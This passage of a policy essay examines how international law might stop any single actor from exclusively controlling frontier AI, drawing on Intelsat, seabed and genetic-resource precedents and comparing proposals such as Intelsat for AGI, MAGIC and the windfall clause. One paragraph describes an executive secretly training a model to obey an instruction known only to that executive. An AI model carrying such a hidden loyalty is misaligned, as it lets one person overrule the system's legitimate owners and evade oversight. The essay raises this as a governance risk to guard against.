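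Whether members could build rival systems was harder to settle. Intelsat's interim agreements had committed them to a single global network and had not allowed regional ones. The United States wanted to keep that rule, but the Europeans were becoming able to build their own satellites. The definitive agreements still referred to a single system but included a procedure for setting up separate ones. So in its first years, Intelsat shared control among its members but restricted what they could build elsewhere.

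Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for more than a decade. The Soviet Union set up a competitor, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Domestic systems began to take business from Intelsat in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s, and in the 1990s fibre-optic cables took over telephone calls between fixed points. Competition forced Intelsat to lower its prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination required it to lower them in poor countries too. The rich members lost interest in supporting it. After the Cold War, the United States also had less reason to use satellite service to win over poorer countries, and the members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

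### What the United States gained by sharing

The United States did not need its allies' money or technology. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors, who wanted more shares than it offered. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they couldn't.

But the United States could not have got everything it wanted alone. Other countries had to allow ground stations on their territory, and an international body, in which each country had one vote, allocated radio frequencies. A network that the United States had imposed would also have been poor propaganda. By sharing control, the United States got a geostationary system that covered the world by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing, and avoided an AT&T monopoly. Forethought concludes that Intelsat broadly achieved what its founders intended.

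A communications network becomes more useful to its owner as more countries connect to it, while an atomic bomb becomes less useful to its owner when other countries have one too. This probably explains more of the difference between the two cases than the quality of the negotiators does. AI has some of both qualities, which complicates the comparison. An AI company earns more when more countries use its system, but a government that hopes for military superiority would lose by sharing it.

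The question of who goes first was also easier to settle for Intelsat. The United States controlled the early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use, and promised to accept less influence later. All sides expected the American technological lead to shrink, which would strengthen the Europeans' bargaining position. If the United States had broken its promise, the Europeans would still have had their telephone cables and whatever technical knowledge they had acquired, and their survival would not have been at stake.

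The same bargain would be much riskier with superintelligence. If AI speeds up AI research, the leader could be further ahead by the time they renegotiated, and its partners would have nothing to bargain with. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might be less willing to trade away later influence if it expected its dominance to grow. Partners in such a project would need something at the start that they could keep if the promise failed. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan offered a version of this by spreading its plants across several countries, but only after the transition.

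### Where frontier AI fits

| | Atomic energy, 1946 | Intelsat, 1964 | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Very high, with few civilian uses yet | Moderate; armed forces had separate classified satellites | High, and from the same systems that companies sell |
| Leader's lead | A monopoly that lasted three more years | Long enough that Europe could not build a rival | Usually a few months among American companies, and rarely over a year ahead of China |
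| Parties | A commission of twelve, but two hostile powers decided the outcome | The United States and its allies, with the Europeans negotiating as a bloc | Two rival powers, several companies and the countries that supply chips |
| Secrecy | High on both sides | Low among members, except for military technology | Much published research, but secret weights at the frontier |
| Price of staying out | An arms race that the Soviet Union had already entered | No part in the only global network | Low for a country that can build its own system, potentially very high for others |

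Like Intelsat's satellites, frontier AI is mainly a commercial technology, but it is harder to separate from military use. Intelsat's members could leave their classified satellites out of the agreement. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or an army exploit them, so governments could not easily share commercial models while keeping military ones to themselves.

The bomb is closer to AI in military importance, but once a country has enough bombs to retaliate after a nuclear attack, more add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious such point for AI. The Soviet Union could refuse the Baruch Plan, build enough bombs and feel reasonably safe, while a country that refused an AI agreement might have to keep racing indefinitely. That makes an agreement more valuable to everyone, but it also increases the reward for breaking one.

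The lead in AI looks more like the lead of 1946 than that of 1964, because a rival is capable of catching up. A state with a short lead ought to give up less by sharing, since its monopoly will end soon anyway. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants made this argument when they told the government that the American monopoly could not last and that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. The argument had little effect on officials who believed they could stay ahead.

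Hatz notes that researchers often treat advanced chips as AI's equivalent of uranium, a physical input that governments could control. The comparison is useful because few companies can make the chips. Forethought points out that the United States depends on TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands, which makes essential equipment. Its allies would therefore have more bargaining power than they had over satellites. But uranium had few non-nuclear uses in 1946, so the Authority could have taken all of it without disrupting much. An authority that took over every advanced chip would run a large part of the world's computing.

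Sharing control of advanced AI would also mean taking some of it from companies. In 1946 the US government owned the bombs and the plants, so it could offer to share control of them without shareholders' approval. In 1962 Congress authorized COMSAT before AT&T had a satellite network, and reserved half the shares for the carriers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already have working AI systems, customers and investors. A government that wanted to share control of those systems would first have to acquire some control over them, by purchase, regulation or force.

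The choice of members matters most. Intelsat shows that a leader may share control with allies who cannot compete with it, but the Soviet Union was outside from the start and had only a weak alternative. Forethought's proposed "Intelsat for AGI" would also be easiest to establish among a few American allies. That would leave out China, which already has its own frontier developers and would have as little reason to trust the new body as Stalin had to trust the one Baruch proposed.

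## What would count as appropriating an AI system or its outputs?

Governments that wanted to forbid the appropriation of frontier AI would have to decide what the ban covers. On the Moon, it covers the ground. The choice is harder for an AI system, because a ban could cover its weights, compute and methods, the power to direct it, or the outputs that somebody can sell.

### Does the legal idea transfer?

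Nobody owned the Moon or the deep seabed when governments made rules for them, so nobody had to give up property. Frontier models already belong to companies. A ban on new claims would let those companies keep their existing models, much as the Antarctic Treaty left seven countries' existing territorial claims in place. A ban that covered existing models would be expropriation, and many constitutions require the state to pay for what it expropriates.

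The company's data centres also stand on some state's territory, not in a global commons. Goonesekere (2023), in *International Treaty Negotiations*, argues that common heritage has become customary law, based on the near-universal support for a new treaty on high seas biodiversity. But this argument covers only "areas beyond national jurisdiction", so it does not apply to a data centre in Virginia.

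Because an AI system's weights can be copied, a company appropriates them by keeping them secret from others, rather than by using them up as a miner does with seabed nodules. A ban on appropriating weights would therefore amount to a duty to give others access to them or a say over them. The nearest equivalent in the seabed rules was the contractors' duty to supply mining technology to the Enterprise, a duty that governments dropped in 1994.

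A model also exists only because somebody paid to build it. The Moon will exist whether or not anyone may own it, but investors may not fund a model they cannot control. Chalakkal and Simi K K, in *Marine biodiversity management from the global commons* (2025), use a definition of natural resources as things "not made by humans", which excludes AI models. People who fear superintelligence might welcome the lost investment, but governments would then have to defend a non-appropriation rule as a way to slow AI development.

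### The case for calling AI common heritage

In *Artificial Intelligence as Global Commons and the “International Law Supremacy” Principle* (2018), Tzimas concedes that AI can hardly be called a space, but proposes temporarily treating AI systems and their creations as common heritage, with open research on them. This status would apply between the present, when companies own AI, and the time when fully autonomous AI needs its own legal personality, which Tzimas expects to happen eventually. Tzimas's main reason is that a creation that does not follow from the original programming is not really the programmer's work, so a patent on it would give the programmer an unfair advantage.

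The Substack writer amade goes further than Tzimas and argues that once AI builds its own successor, any maker's right belongs to the machine. Property law does not usually work this way. A farmer who owns a cow also owns its calf, without having designed it. On amade's view, income that derives from centuries of accumulated human knowledge is economic rent, meaning income its recipient did nothing to produce. That would be a reason to tax AI income heavily, but it does not show that nobody may control the system that earns it.

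A more common argument starts from the training data. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, compares AI with the enclosure of English common land between about 1600 and 1800, when landowners privatized land that villagers had rights to use. Large language models learn from roughly the whole internet. Williams cites Kandpal and Raffel's calculation that the training material would be the largest cost of a major model if developers had to pay for it, and concludes that this material accounts for most of the model's value.

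Williams notes that AI companies all reuse the same basic public datasets. Suppose two companies train on the same public text, and one earns $100 billion from its model while the other earns $80 billion. The text may help explain the $80 billion that both can earn, but not the $20 billion difference. Their use of public data is therefore a fairly good reason for the public to share in what all AI companies earn, but a poor reason to forbid one company's lead, which is what could give a project exclusive control of superintelligence.

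Enclosure also deprived villagers of the land, whereas the text is still on the internet. Williams argues that AI instead harms this commons through machine-written "slop spam", which undermines the social systems that maintain it. This seems a real harm, but a developer could cause it without exclusive control of anything.

Paying the people who produced the data would not make AI common heritage, because common heritage has no owners. Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books, and RadicalxChange describes a proposal to give people equity in the models they helped train. Both the settlement and the proposal treat the data as the property of particular people, and the proposal would also give a model millions of owners.

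The argument from shared risk applies to everyone, including people who have never written anything, but exposure to a risk does not by itself make someone an owner. People who live downwind of a chemical plant have a claim to safety, and perhaps to compensation, without owning the plant.

Officials use similar language more loosely. Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson as saying that major countries should not own AI. Sputnik's *Individual Countries, Companies Must Not Monopolize AI* (2026) reports that a Russian deputy foreign minister wants AI to serve all countries rather than a narrow circle of states and corporations. These are political statements, not claims about existing law, and neither speaker specifies which part of an AI system they mean.

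### Weights, compute and training methods

Appropriating weights would mean holding the only usable copies. Weights are protected mainly by trade secret law, which in most countries covers information that is valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. It lets a company sue an employee who sells its weights, but not a rival who independently trains an equally good model. It is unclear whether copyright covers weights, since no human chose the numbers. A government can also control weights it does not own. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule requiring licences to export the most advanced unpublished weights, though it dropped the rule in May.

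A company can keep an AI model's weights secret without legally owning them, so a ban on legal ownership would change little. A ban on exclusive control would require the company to publish the weights, give copies to others, or share decisions about their use.

Publishing an AI system might not help most people. Khong and Mon (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Common Heritage of Mankind*, want to free datasets, algorithms and models from intellectual property, and discuss open licences as a way to do it. But Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, points out in a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) that most people can still be unable to use an openly licensed system when the data, computing infrastructure and expertise needed to run it are concentrated elsewhere.

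Compute is ordinary property. The chips and buildings have owners, and customers rent time by contract. The host state can regulate or seize the equipment, and the states that supply chips can refuse to export more. Appropriation here would mean holding so much compute that nobody else could train a comparable system, so it would depend on the holder's share of the world's compute rather than on legal title. Suppose a frontier training run takes three months on 10% of the world's AI chips. If one company owns 30% of the chips, its rivals can still carry out seven such runs at once. If it owns 95%, they would need six months for a single run, even if they pooled all their chips.

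A ban on holding title to the chips would put them under public ownership, as the 1946 plan would have done with uranium. If the ban covered only exclusive control, private owners could keep the chips, with a limit on the share any one actor holds or rents.

Training methods are the techniques that turn data and compute into a capable model. A company can keep them secret or patent some of them, which gives it exclusive rights for about 20 years in return for publishing the method. Google has an American patent on the transformer, the design behind most language models, but it had already published the design and its competitors all use it. Google therefore has title without exclusive control. A company with a secret method has exclusive control without title, and can lose that control when an employee who knows the method moves to a competitor.

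A ban on title to methods could be counterproductive. It would abolish patents but still allow secrecy, so companies would have less reason to publish. A ban on exclusive control would force companies to disclose their methods, but anyone with enough compute could then use those methods, including to build a dangerous system.

### Directing a system without owning it

The power to direct a system is the ability to decide what it does and to overrule anyone who wants something else. No single law grants this power. A board of directors has some of it under company law, a customer may get some by contract, and an engineer may have some because they know a password. Who holds this power also depends on whose instructions the developers trained the model to obey.

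Suppose one company owns a model's weights, another owns the data centre, and a defence ministry rents the whole system for two years. The contract lets the ministry give any instruction and shut out everyone else, including both owners. The ministry owns no part of the system, so a rule that no state may own a superintelligent system would not affect it. The same would be true if an international body owned the weights and leased them to the ministry on those terms.

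Secret control is even harder to catch with a rule about legal ownership. An executive might have the model trained to obey an instruction that only the executive knows. The shareholders would still own the company, and the board would think it was in charge. The executive could in practice overrule everyone who claimed to own the system without claiming to own it themselves, though they might be breaking company or criminal law.

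Regulators enforcing a ban on exclusive control would therefore have to examine who can start, stop or retrain the system, whose instructions prevail, and who can lock others out. The European Union's merger rules already take a similar approach to companies, defining control as the possibility of exercising "decisive influence" over a business, through "rights, contracts or any other means". An AI rule could borrow that test, although regulators can usually read contracts and share registers to establish who controls a company, and a hidden instruction to an AI system might leave no documents.

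The rule would also need a lower limit, because anybody who asks a chatbot for a translation directs a system for a few seconds and keeps others out of that conversation. It should apply only to control over the whole system, or over enough copies of it to have the same effect.

### Outputs and the precedent of genetic resources

An AI system's outputs include discoveries and revenue. A company can protect discoveries by patent, copyright or secrecy. American and British courts have held that only a human can be an inventor, so an invention made entirely by an AI system may get no patent, which is close to what Tzimas wanted. But the company can still keep the invention secret, or name as inventor an employee who contributed to the idea. Revenue, after tax, belongs to whoever earns it. Forbidding anyone to appropriate it would amount to a 100% tax, so a duty to share revenue is more realistic.

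The closest precedents for sharing discoveries concern genes. Chalakkal and Simi K K explain that the value of a genetic resource lies mainly in the information it carries, not in the physical sample. Like an AI model's weights, that information is easy to copy.

AI developers who train on public text and keep the weights secret have an advantage similar to the one seed companies had under a UN undertaking on plant genetic resources. Members of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization adopted the non-binding undertaking in 1983, calling these resources "a heritage of mankind" that should be "available without restriction". It covered traditional crops, many of them from poorer countries, as well as new varieties from commercial breeders, most of them in rich countries. Several rich countries objected to giving away the breeders' varieties, and in 1989 the members agreed that breeders' exclusive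 rights were compatible with the undertaking. Companies could then take traditional seed freely and sell improved seed under exclusive rights.

Poorer countries responded by asserting control of their own. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity gave each government authority over access to genetic resources in its territory. A company that wants them needs the government's consent and must agree on terms. This was awkward for crops, because a modern wheat variety can have ancestors from many countries. In 2001 governments agreed on a shared pool for 64 food and forage crops. Breeders can obtain samples under a standard contract, but may not claim rights that restrict access to the material "in the form received". If they sell a new variety and stop others from using it for further breeding, they owe 0.77% of sales.

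The pool has been much better at providing access than at raising money. It has distributed millions of samples, but the first payment from a company's sales came only in 2018 and was about $119,000. Governments have provided most of the money in the pool's benefit-sharing fund.

UNESCO's 1997 declaration calls the human genome the heritage of humanity "in a symbolic sense" and rejects financial gain from it "in its natural state". The declaration is not binding, and the US patent office kept granting patents on genes that companies had isolated from the body. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that a naturally occurring DNA sequence is not an invention, but it relied on US patent law rather than the declaration. It also still allowed patents on some DNA made in the laboratory. The genome sequence became public mainly because the publicly funded laboratories had agreed in 1996 to release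 their data within a day.

The newest precedent covers marine genetic resources, which are materials from sea plants, animals and microbes whose genes may be useful, such as in medicines. According to Goonesekere, negotiators of the high seas biodiversity treaty had removed the common heritage principle from a draft by May 2019, but restored it after China and a large group of developing countries objected. The United States argued that benefit sharing would "stifle or impede exploration, science, innovation, and entrepreneurship".

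The final text bars states from claiming sovereignty over these resources and lists common heritage among its guiding principles. Users must report what they collect to a shared information system called a clearing house. Countries must share the benefits fairly, including those from digital copies of genetic sequences. But the treaty does not forbid companies from patenting what they develop, and negotiators remained divided on intellectual property, among other issues.

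Goonesekere expects companies to pay for high seas genetic resources for the first time, but governments still have to decide how much and when. Until they do, developed countries are supposed to contribute to a fund in proportion to their share of the treaty's budget. The treaty entered into force on 17 January 2026 with 83 parties, according to IISD, and LSE's *What was the need for the BBNJ Agreement* reports 89 by May. The United Nations has scheduled the parties' first meeting for January 2027, so it is not yet known whether companies will pay.

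### A drug designed from public data

Suppose an AI system designs a heart drug from published papers and public databases. The company that runs the system spends $500 million on clinical trials and then sells $2 billion of the drug a year. For the table, also suppose that each rule covers both the AI system and its outputs, and that the benefit-sharing rate is 1% of sales.

| | Ban on title | Ban on exclusive control | Benefit-sharing duty |
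|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | Stays open | Stays open | Stays open |
| AI system | Nobody owns it, but the company can keep it secret | The company may own it, but others share in decisions about its use | The company owns and controls it |
| Drug molecule | No patent, so any qualified manufacturer may copy it | The company may hold a patent, but must license others | The company may hold a patent and refuse licences |
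| Trial results | Nobody owns them, but the company can keep them secret | Other manufacturers can use them, perhaps for a fee | The company may keep them secret |
| Revenue | The company keeps what it earns in competition with copies | The company keeps its sales income and licence fees | The company pays $20 million a year and keeps the rest |

The ban on title would probably make the drug cheap, but somebody would still have to pay for the trials. A competitor that had not spent the $500 million could sell the same pill for less, so the company might never start the trials without public money. (A real ban would also have to exempt the pills themselves, or nobody could sell them.)

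Under the benefit-sharing duty, the company would have good reason to finish the drug, but it could also charge a price that most patients cannot afford, or shelve the drug to protect an older one. If it shelved the drug, there would be no sales and so nothing to share. The ban on exclusive control deals with both problems, but its effect would depend on the licence fee. A fee of $1 a pack would make the company's patent worth little, while a fee of $1,000 would keep most competitors out.

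Drugs are also an easy case, because a chemist can buy a pill and find out what is in it. If the same AI system discovered a cheaper way to make chips, the company could use the process in its own factory for years without telling anyone. A ban on patents would not prevent this, and a duty to license the process would help only people who knew it existed.

### An owner with duties to others

Something can be common heritage and still have an owner. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV (2026) counts patents, algorithms, digital platforms, infrastructure and data among the goods intended for everyone. He accepts private property in them but subordinates it to that purpose, so he objects to their concentration in a few hands "without adequate forms of sharing and access".

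*Common Heritage as Public Trust* (Mirasola, 2024) develops a legal version of this idea for resources such as minerals in space. In a trust, one person holds title to property but must manage it for someone else's benefit. Under the American public trust doctrine, state governments hold certain natural resources in trust for their citizens. In 1892, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that Illinois could not permanently give a large part of Chicago's waterfront to a railway company.

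Mirasola asks four questions about any such trust: what it covers, who benefits, who the trustee is and how it must protect what it holds, and what the beneficiaries can do if the trustee fails. Protection can range from a complete ban on use or sale, through active supervision, to a requirement that any use be consistent with the trust's purpose. American courts mostly choose the last. California's supreme court went further in a 1983 case about streams that feed Mono Lake. Los Angeles had permits to take the water, but the court held that the state had to keep supervising how much the city took.

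Mirasola does not apply the framework to AI, but the framework avoids two of the difficulties with the comparison to space, because a trust can cover something that already has an owner and is on a state's territory. The company in the drug example could keep its patent and its AI system, but it might have a duty to bring the drug to market and supply poorer countries at a price they could pay. A supervisor could stop it from using the system against the beneficiaries. The trust could cover the power to direct the system as well as the weights, so a ministry that rented the system would take on the same duties.

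The purpose of the trust would affect how much access the trustee had to allow. One reason Mirasola gives for placing a resource in trust is that general use would bring greater economic benefits than use by one owner. That reason applies well to a medical discovery, but not to instructions for a biological weapon. For dangerous capabilities, the trustee's duty might be to prevent access.

The American doctrine also treats the public's right to rivers and shores as older than any private title, a foundation that AI lacks. That priority is why critics such as the legal scholar James Huffman complain that the doctrine lets governments restrict owners without compensation. A company that built a model can reply that the public had no right in the model before it existed. The argument from training data might establish an earlier right, since the public text came first, but courts would have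 to accept a public right in text that copyright law mostly treats as private property or as free for anyone to use.

Enforcement is an even bigger gap. In many American states, citizens can sue a government that neglects its duties as trustee. Mirasola notes that no international tribunal lets citizens do the same under the law of the sea, and that the Seabed Disputes Chamber hears only states, the seabed institutions and mining contractors. If humanity were the beneficiary of an AI trust, the girl in Azerbaijan would have a right to fair treatment by an American developer but no court where she could claim it.

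## What would a rule against exclusive control look like in practice?

No treaty text, in force or in draft, seems to apply a non-appropriation principle to AI. *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 review by the Institute for Law & AI, sorts 49 proposals for new international bodies into seven models, from scientific panels to joint research, none of which is a ban on appropriation. In September 2026, a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that humans must keep control of AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). Control by a single company's board would satisfy that declaration, since the board's members are human. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would forbid anyone from building superintelligence, which makes a rule about who controls it unnecessary.

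Several proposals do try to prevent exclusive control by other means, mainly by spreading votes, shares or money.

### Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed proposal is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note by William MacAskill. It describes how an organisation called Intelsat for AGI would work and includes a draft treaty in plain English. MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong and doesn't currently plan to take the research further, but the note is concrete enough to test.

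The organisation would have nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence with each other. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen for their place in the chip supply chain. Taiwan could join only later, since China would be less likely to take part if Taiwan were a founder. Other countries, including China, could buy in, as could large companies.

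Members would finance the project and share its profits in proportion to their investment. They would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) without the organisation's approval. They would also have to accept oversight to check that the new model could not do much AI research by itself, because that ability might let an outsider advance faster than the project.

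The organisation would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build AGI and eventually superintelligence, and would own the resulting models. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, because it would also give the organisation a long enough lead to slow down at dangerous moments.

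A country that stayed outside the organisation would be "in good standing" if it had verifiably kept to the training limit and had not attacked members, for example by hacking them. It could then buy access to some of the organisation's models, trade in AI products and receive a fraction of the profits. Members would promise to give it a fair share of newly valuable resources and not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would get none of this, and members would cut them out of all AI-related trade.

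The payments would be modest. The plan reserves 10% of the equity for countries in good standing, with half divided equally among them and half divided by population. Suppose the project distributed $1 trillion of profit in a year and every country qualified. Brazil would receive about $1.6 billion, or $7 for each Brazilian. The United States would receive at least $520 billion, or about $1,500 for each American. However, it would have invested in proportion to its share, while Brazil would have paid nothing.

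### Could the United States outvote everyone?

The draft treaty gives the United States 52% of the equity and the other eight founders a combined 15%. Another 10% goes to countries in good standing, and later members can buy the remaining 23% in stages. Votes are allocated by equity, but companies get no votes.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need a two-thirds majority. These include choosing the company that builds AGI, setting limits on what the AI is trained to value and obey, deploying a model, releasing its weights, deciding who is in good standing, and amending the treaty.

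If every share carried a vote, the United States would be 14.7 percentage points short of two-thirds. The nine founders together would have 67%, just enough to outvote the rest of the world. But some shares carry no votes, and the draft does not say whether these count towards the total. If they do count, the United States can never reach two-thirds alone. If they don't, its position depends on who holds the other shares:

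| Shares with votes | US | Other founders | Countries in good standing | Later buyers | Could the US pass a major decision alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 52% | 15% | 10% | 23% | No |
| All except the 23% for later buyers | 67.5% | 19.5% | 13% | None | Yes |
| All except the reserved 10% | 57.8% | 16.7% | None | 25.6% | No |
| Founders' shares only | 77.6% | 22.4% | None | None | Yes |

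The second row would apply if companies bought the whole 23%, and also on the first day, before anyone had bought any of it. So the United States would start with 52 of 77 voting points, or 67.5%.

The reserved 10% may also carry no votes, because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only. In that case, the United States would hold two-thirds of the votes on its own whenever at least 12 of the 23 points were unsold or belonged to companies. Even India would get only about 0.9% of the equity from the reserved shares, and a country needs more than 1% of the investment for a seat on the board.

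In the main proposal, a major decision also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, so the United States would always need five other founders. But the draft treaty's voting clause leaves this condition out. Since amending the treaty is a major decision, the United States could rewrite the whole agreement if it held two-thirds of the votes. The omission is probably an oversight, and could easily be fixed by using the wording from the original Intelsat agreement, which required other members' votes on top of the American ones.

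Correcting the clause would still leave a gap in the list of major decisions. The list includes deploying a model but not starting a training run, and it is unclear whether "deploying" covers using a finished model for AI research inside the project. That research could turn AGI into superintelligence. The members could close the gap through a responsible scaling policy, meaning rules that tie further development to safety measures, which the draft requires two-thirds of the votes to adopt. If they didn't, the United States could take the most important step with its 52% of the votes.

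### Divided weights and kill switches

A country that hosts the data centres might ignore a vote it lost. Forethought therefore proposes to put half the computing power in founding countries other than the United States, and to give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the data centres. The founders would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among themselves, so that nobody could use them unless six of the nine agreed.

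A method called secret sharing makes this possible. In the simplest case, any two of three countries must agree to unlock the weights. The key is a number, the height at which a certain straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each country receives one other point on the line. A single point lies on infinitely many lines, so it reveals nothing about the key, but any two points determine the line and therefore the key. To require six out of nine, the method replaces the line with a more complicated curve that takes six points to determine.

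This would constrain the United States much more than the votes do. Any four founders could keep the weights locked, and any six could unlock them without American consent. But a computer ordinarily has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so once six founders agreed to start it, whoever controlled the building might be able to copy the weights. The company that trained the model would also have held the weights before anyone divided them.

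If any founder could use the kill switches alone, New Zealand could halt the whole project. Forethought thinks the United States might refuse this, and suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. The draft treaty mentions neither kill switches nor divided weights, so a government that signed it as written would get only voting rights.

### A company anyone can invest in

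*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving development to one or more companies and encouraging people and governments worldwide to buy shares in them. In one version, a single American company, "AGI Corp", leads the field. Foreign governments and their citizens may invest, perhaps with a limit of 20% per country. The company puts some of its data centres abroad, and the United States promises not to nationalise it or force foreign shareholders out.

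Bostrom argues that property law already exists and may be more reliable than a new institution. Politicians and wealthy people who own shares would have a personal reason to defend the company's independence, and a rival country could invest in the company instead of racing against it. The American government could still regulate the company, and could block a product or stop development until the company met safety standards. Bostrom intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence and thinks governance might need to change fundamentally after that.

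Anyone with enough money could share in the profits, but a very small group could still control the company. In Bostrom's example, there are three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and the last class might go to founders. If founders held one share in every thousand, all in that class, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 1,000 votes for every 999 held by others. They would control the company while receiving a thousandth of its profits. Bostrom says the numbers are only examples and that votes should ideally be widely spread, but the model doesn't require them to be.

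Bostrom concedes that poor people would have very little influence, but replies that a nationalised American project would exclude 95.8% of humanity. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. World share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92, and a project that belonged equally to all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. This difference in ownership is small, and it doesn't carry over to control if a few people hold the shares with 1,000 votes each.

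Bostrom also suggests a more flexible kill switch. Several foreign governments would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine governments and a minimum of four messages, six governments would have to withhold their messages to cause a shutdown, so no single country could extract concessions by threatening one. The keys could also protect foreign investors if the United States tried to seize the company.

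The model is nearly the opposite of a ban on title, since it would protect private ownership of AI more firmly than current law does. It could still prevent exclusive control, particularly if several companies kept competing. In the single-company version, though, governments might restrict competitors' access to chips and let AGI Corp buy them up, so whether control was exclusive would depend on how votes were distributed inside that company.

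### One laboratory for the whole world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single institution with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Signatory governments would make cloud companies block all other training runs above a suggested limit of 10²⁴ operations. That is a thousandth of the limit in Intelsat for AGI and far less than today's leading models use in training. Signatories would also deny AI chips to countries that did not join.

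MAGIC's researchers would work in one of the most secure facilities on Earth, perhaps in Singapore, with no internet connection. They would first try to match the capabilities of existing systems using designs they could prove safe, and would build something more capable only if they succeeded. The first products would probably be scientific, such as new medical treatments. Since knowledge costs almost nothing to copy, every signatory could have it.

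The proposal does not include voting rules. *Taking control* (2023), a wider policy plan that includes MAGIC, says that innovation would proceed once "world leaders and AI experts" had judged it safe. If each country had one vote, many small states could outvote the countries that paid for the facility, whereas if votes were weighted by financial contribution, the United States and China might run MAGIC between them. MAGIC would stop private companies from controlling superintelligence, but whether it would stop a government from doing so depends on how votes are allocated.

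Membership would not guarantee access to the laboratory either. Hausenloy and colleagues expect security to require broad participation in the ban but narrow participation in the most advanced research, so a country could close its own AI projects and have no researcher at the site. A single site is also easier to seize than data centres in several countries. Hausenloy and colleagues consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, but note that this would make security and control harder.

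### A promise to share the winnings

The windfall clause concerns only money. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggest that AI companies promise to donate part of any extremely large profits, and do so before any of them has a serious prospect of earning such profits. The rate would rise with a company's profit as a share of world output, much as income tax rises with income. Their example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars):

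| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit taxed at this rate | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | Nothing |

The company would owe $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit. World output is now over $110 trillion, so payments would start at roughly $110 billion of annual profit, about what the most profitable companies already earn. The first payments would be very small, partly to show that the clause works before large sums are at stake.

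A company could agree to this cheaply now, because it will probably never earn that much. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that the expected cost today would be about $650 million for a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year. They think American law would allow the directors to sign, since courts judge such a promise by what it was expected to cost when it was made. They accept that taxation might be better overall, but point out that a clause needs only the company's consent and can send money abroad.

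The clause would leave the company in complete control of its AI. It also applies to profits, so a company that spent its income on research might report little profit and owe little. This weakness matters particularly for superintelligence, because a leader trying to outgrow everyone else would spend its income that way. A government project that sold nothing would owe nothing. This problem could arise even without the strategic accounting that O'Keefe and colleagues worry about.

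### A convention triggered by a threshold

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a plan to choose the rules once an intelligence explosion begins. Governments would define the threshold for this in advance, and a panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, would decide when AI had crossed it. The United States would then pause frontier development for a month and host a convention to draft treaties on issues including limits on AI development, new weapons and the division of resources in space. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused as well and did not try to steal model weights.

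The convention would be a natural occasion to adopt a non-appropriation rule, but the plan does not commit anyone to one. Delegates would contribute ideas, but the United States would probably still make the final decisions. A month is also very short. The first Intelsat agreements took around two years, even though most of the governments negotiating them were allies. The convention could go faster if governments had already written most of the text, and they could extend the pause if necessary.

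The threshold would have to come before any country had far more power than the rest, while the others could still bargain, but late enough for political leaders to believe that an intelligence explosion was near. There might be no such moment, because leaders might be convinced only by seeing one country pull far ahead. The convention would then meet after the others had lost their bargaining power.

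### How the designs compare

None of the five designs includes a ban on sovereignty, since the machines would stand on some state's territory. They differ on the other three rules:

| Design | Who decides | Who profits | Who is shut out | Rules it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | The US on most matters; two-thirds of votes on major ones | Investors, with 10% of equity for countries in good standing | Non-members from decisions; countries not in good standing from AI trade | Sharing of benefits; no exclusive control only if the founders' condition is in the treaty |
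| Open global investment | Company boards and shareholders, under the host state's laws | Shareholders, and governments through tax | People who cannot afford shares | No exclusive control, if votes are widely spread |
| MAGIC | Not specified | Signatories | Companies from development; non-signatories from chips and benefits | No private title to advanced AI, in effect; sharing among signatories |
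| Windfall clause | The company | Shareholders, and whoever receives the donations | Everyone else from decisions | Sharing of benefits, but only above the profit threshold |
| Threshold convention | Probably the US, with advice from delegates | Not yet settled | Countries that do not pause | None until governments adopt them |

### Is a shared monopoly appropriation by a club?

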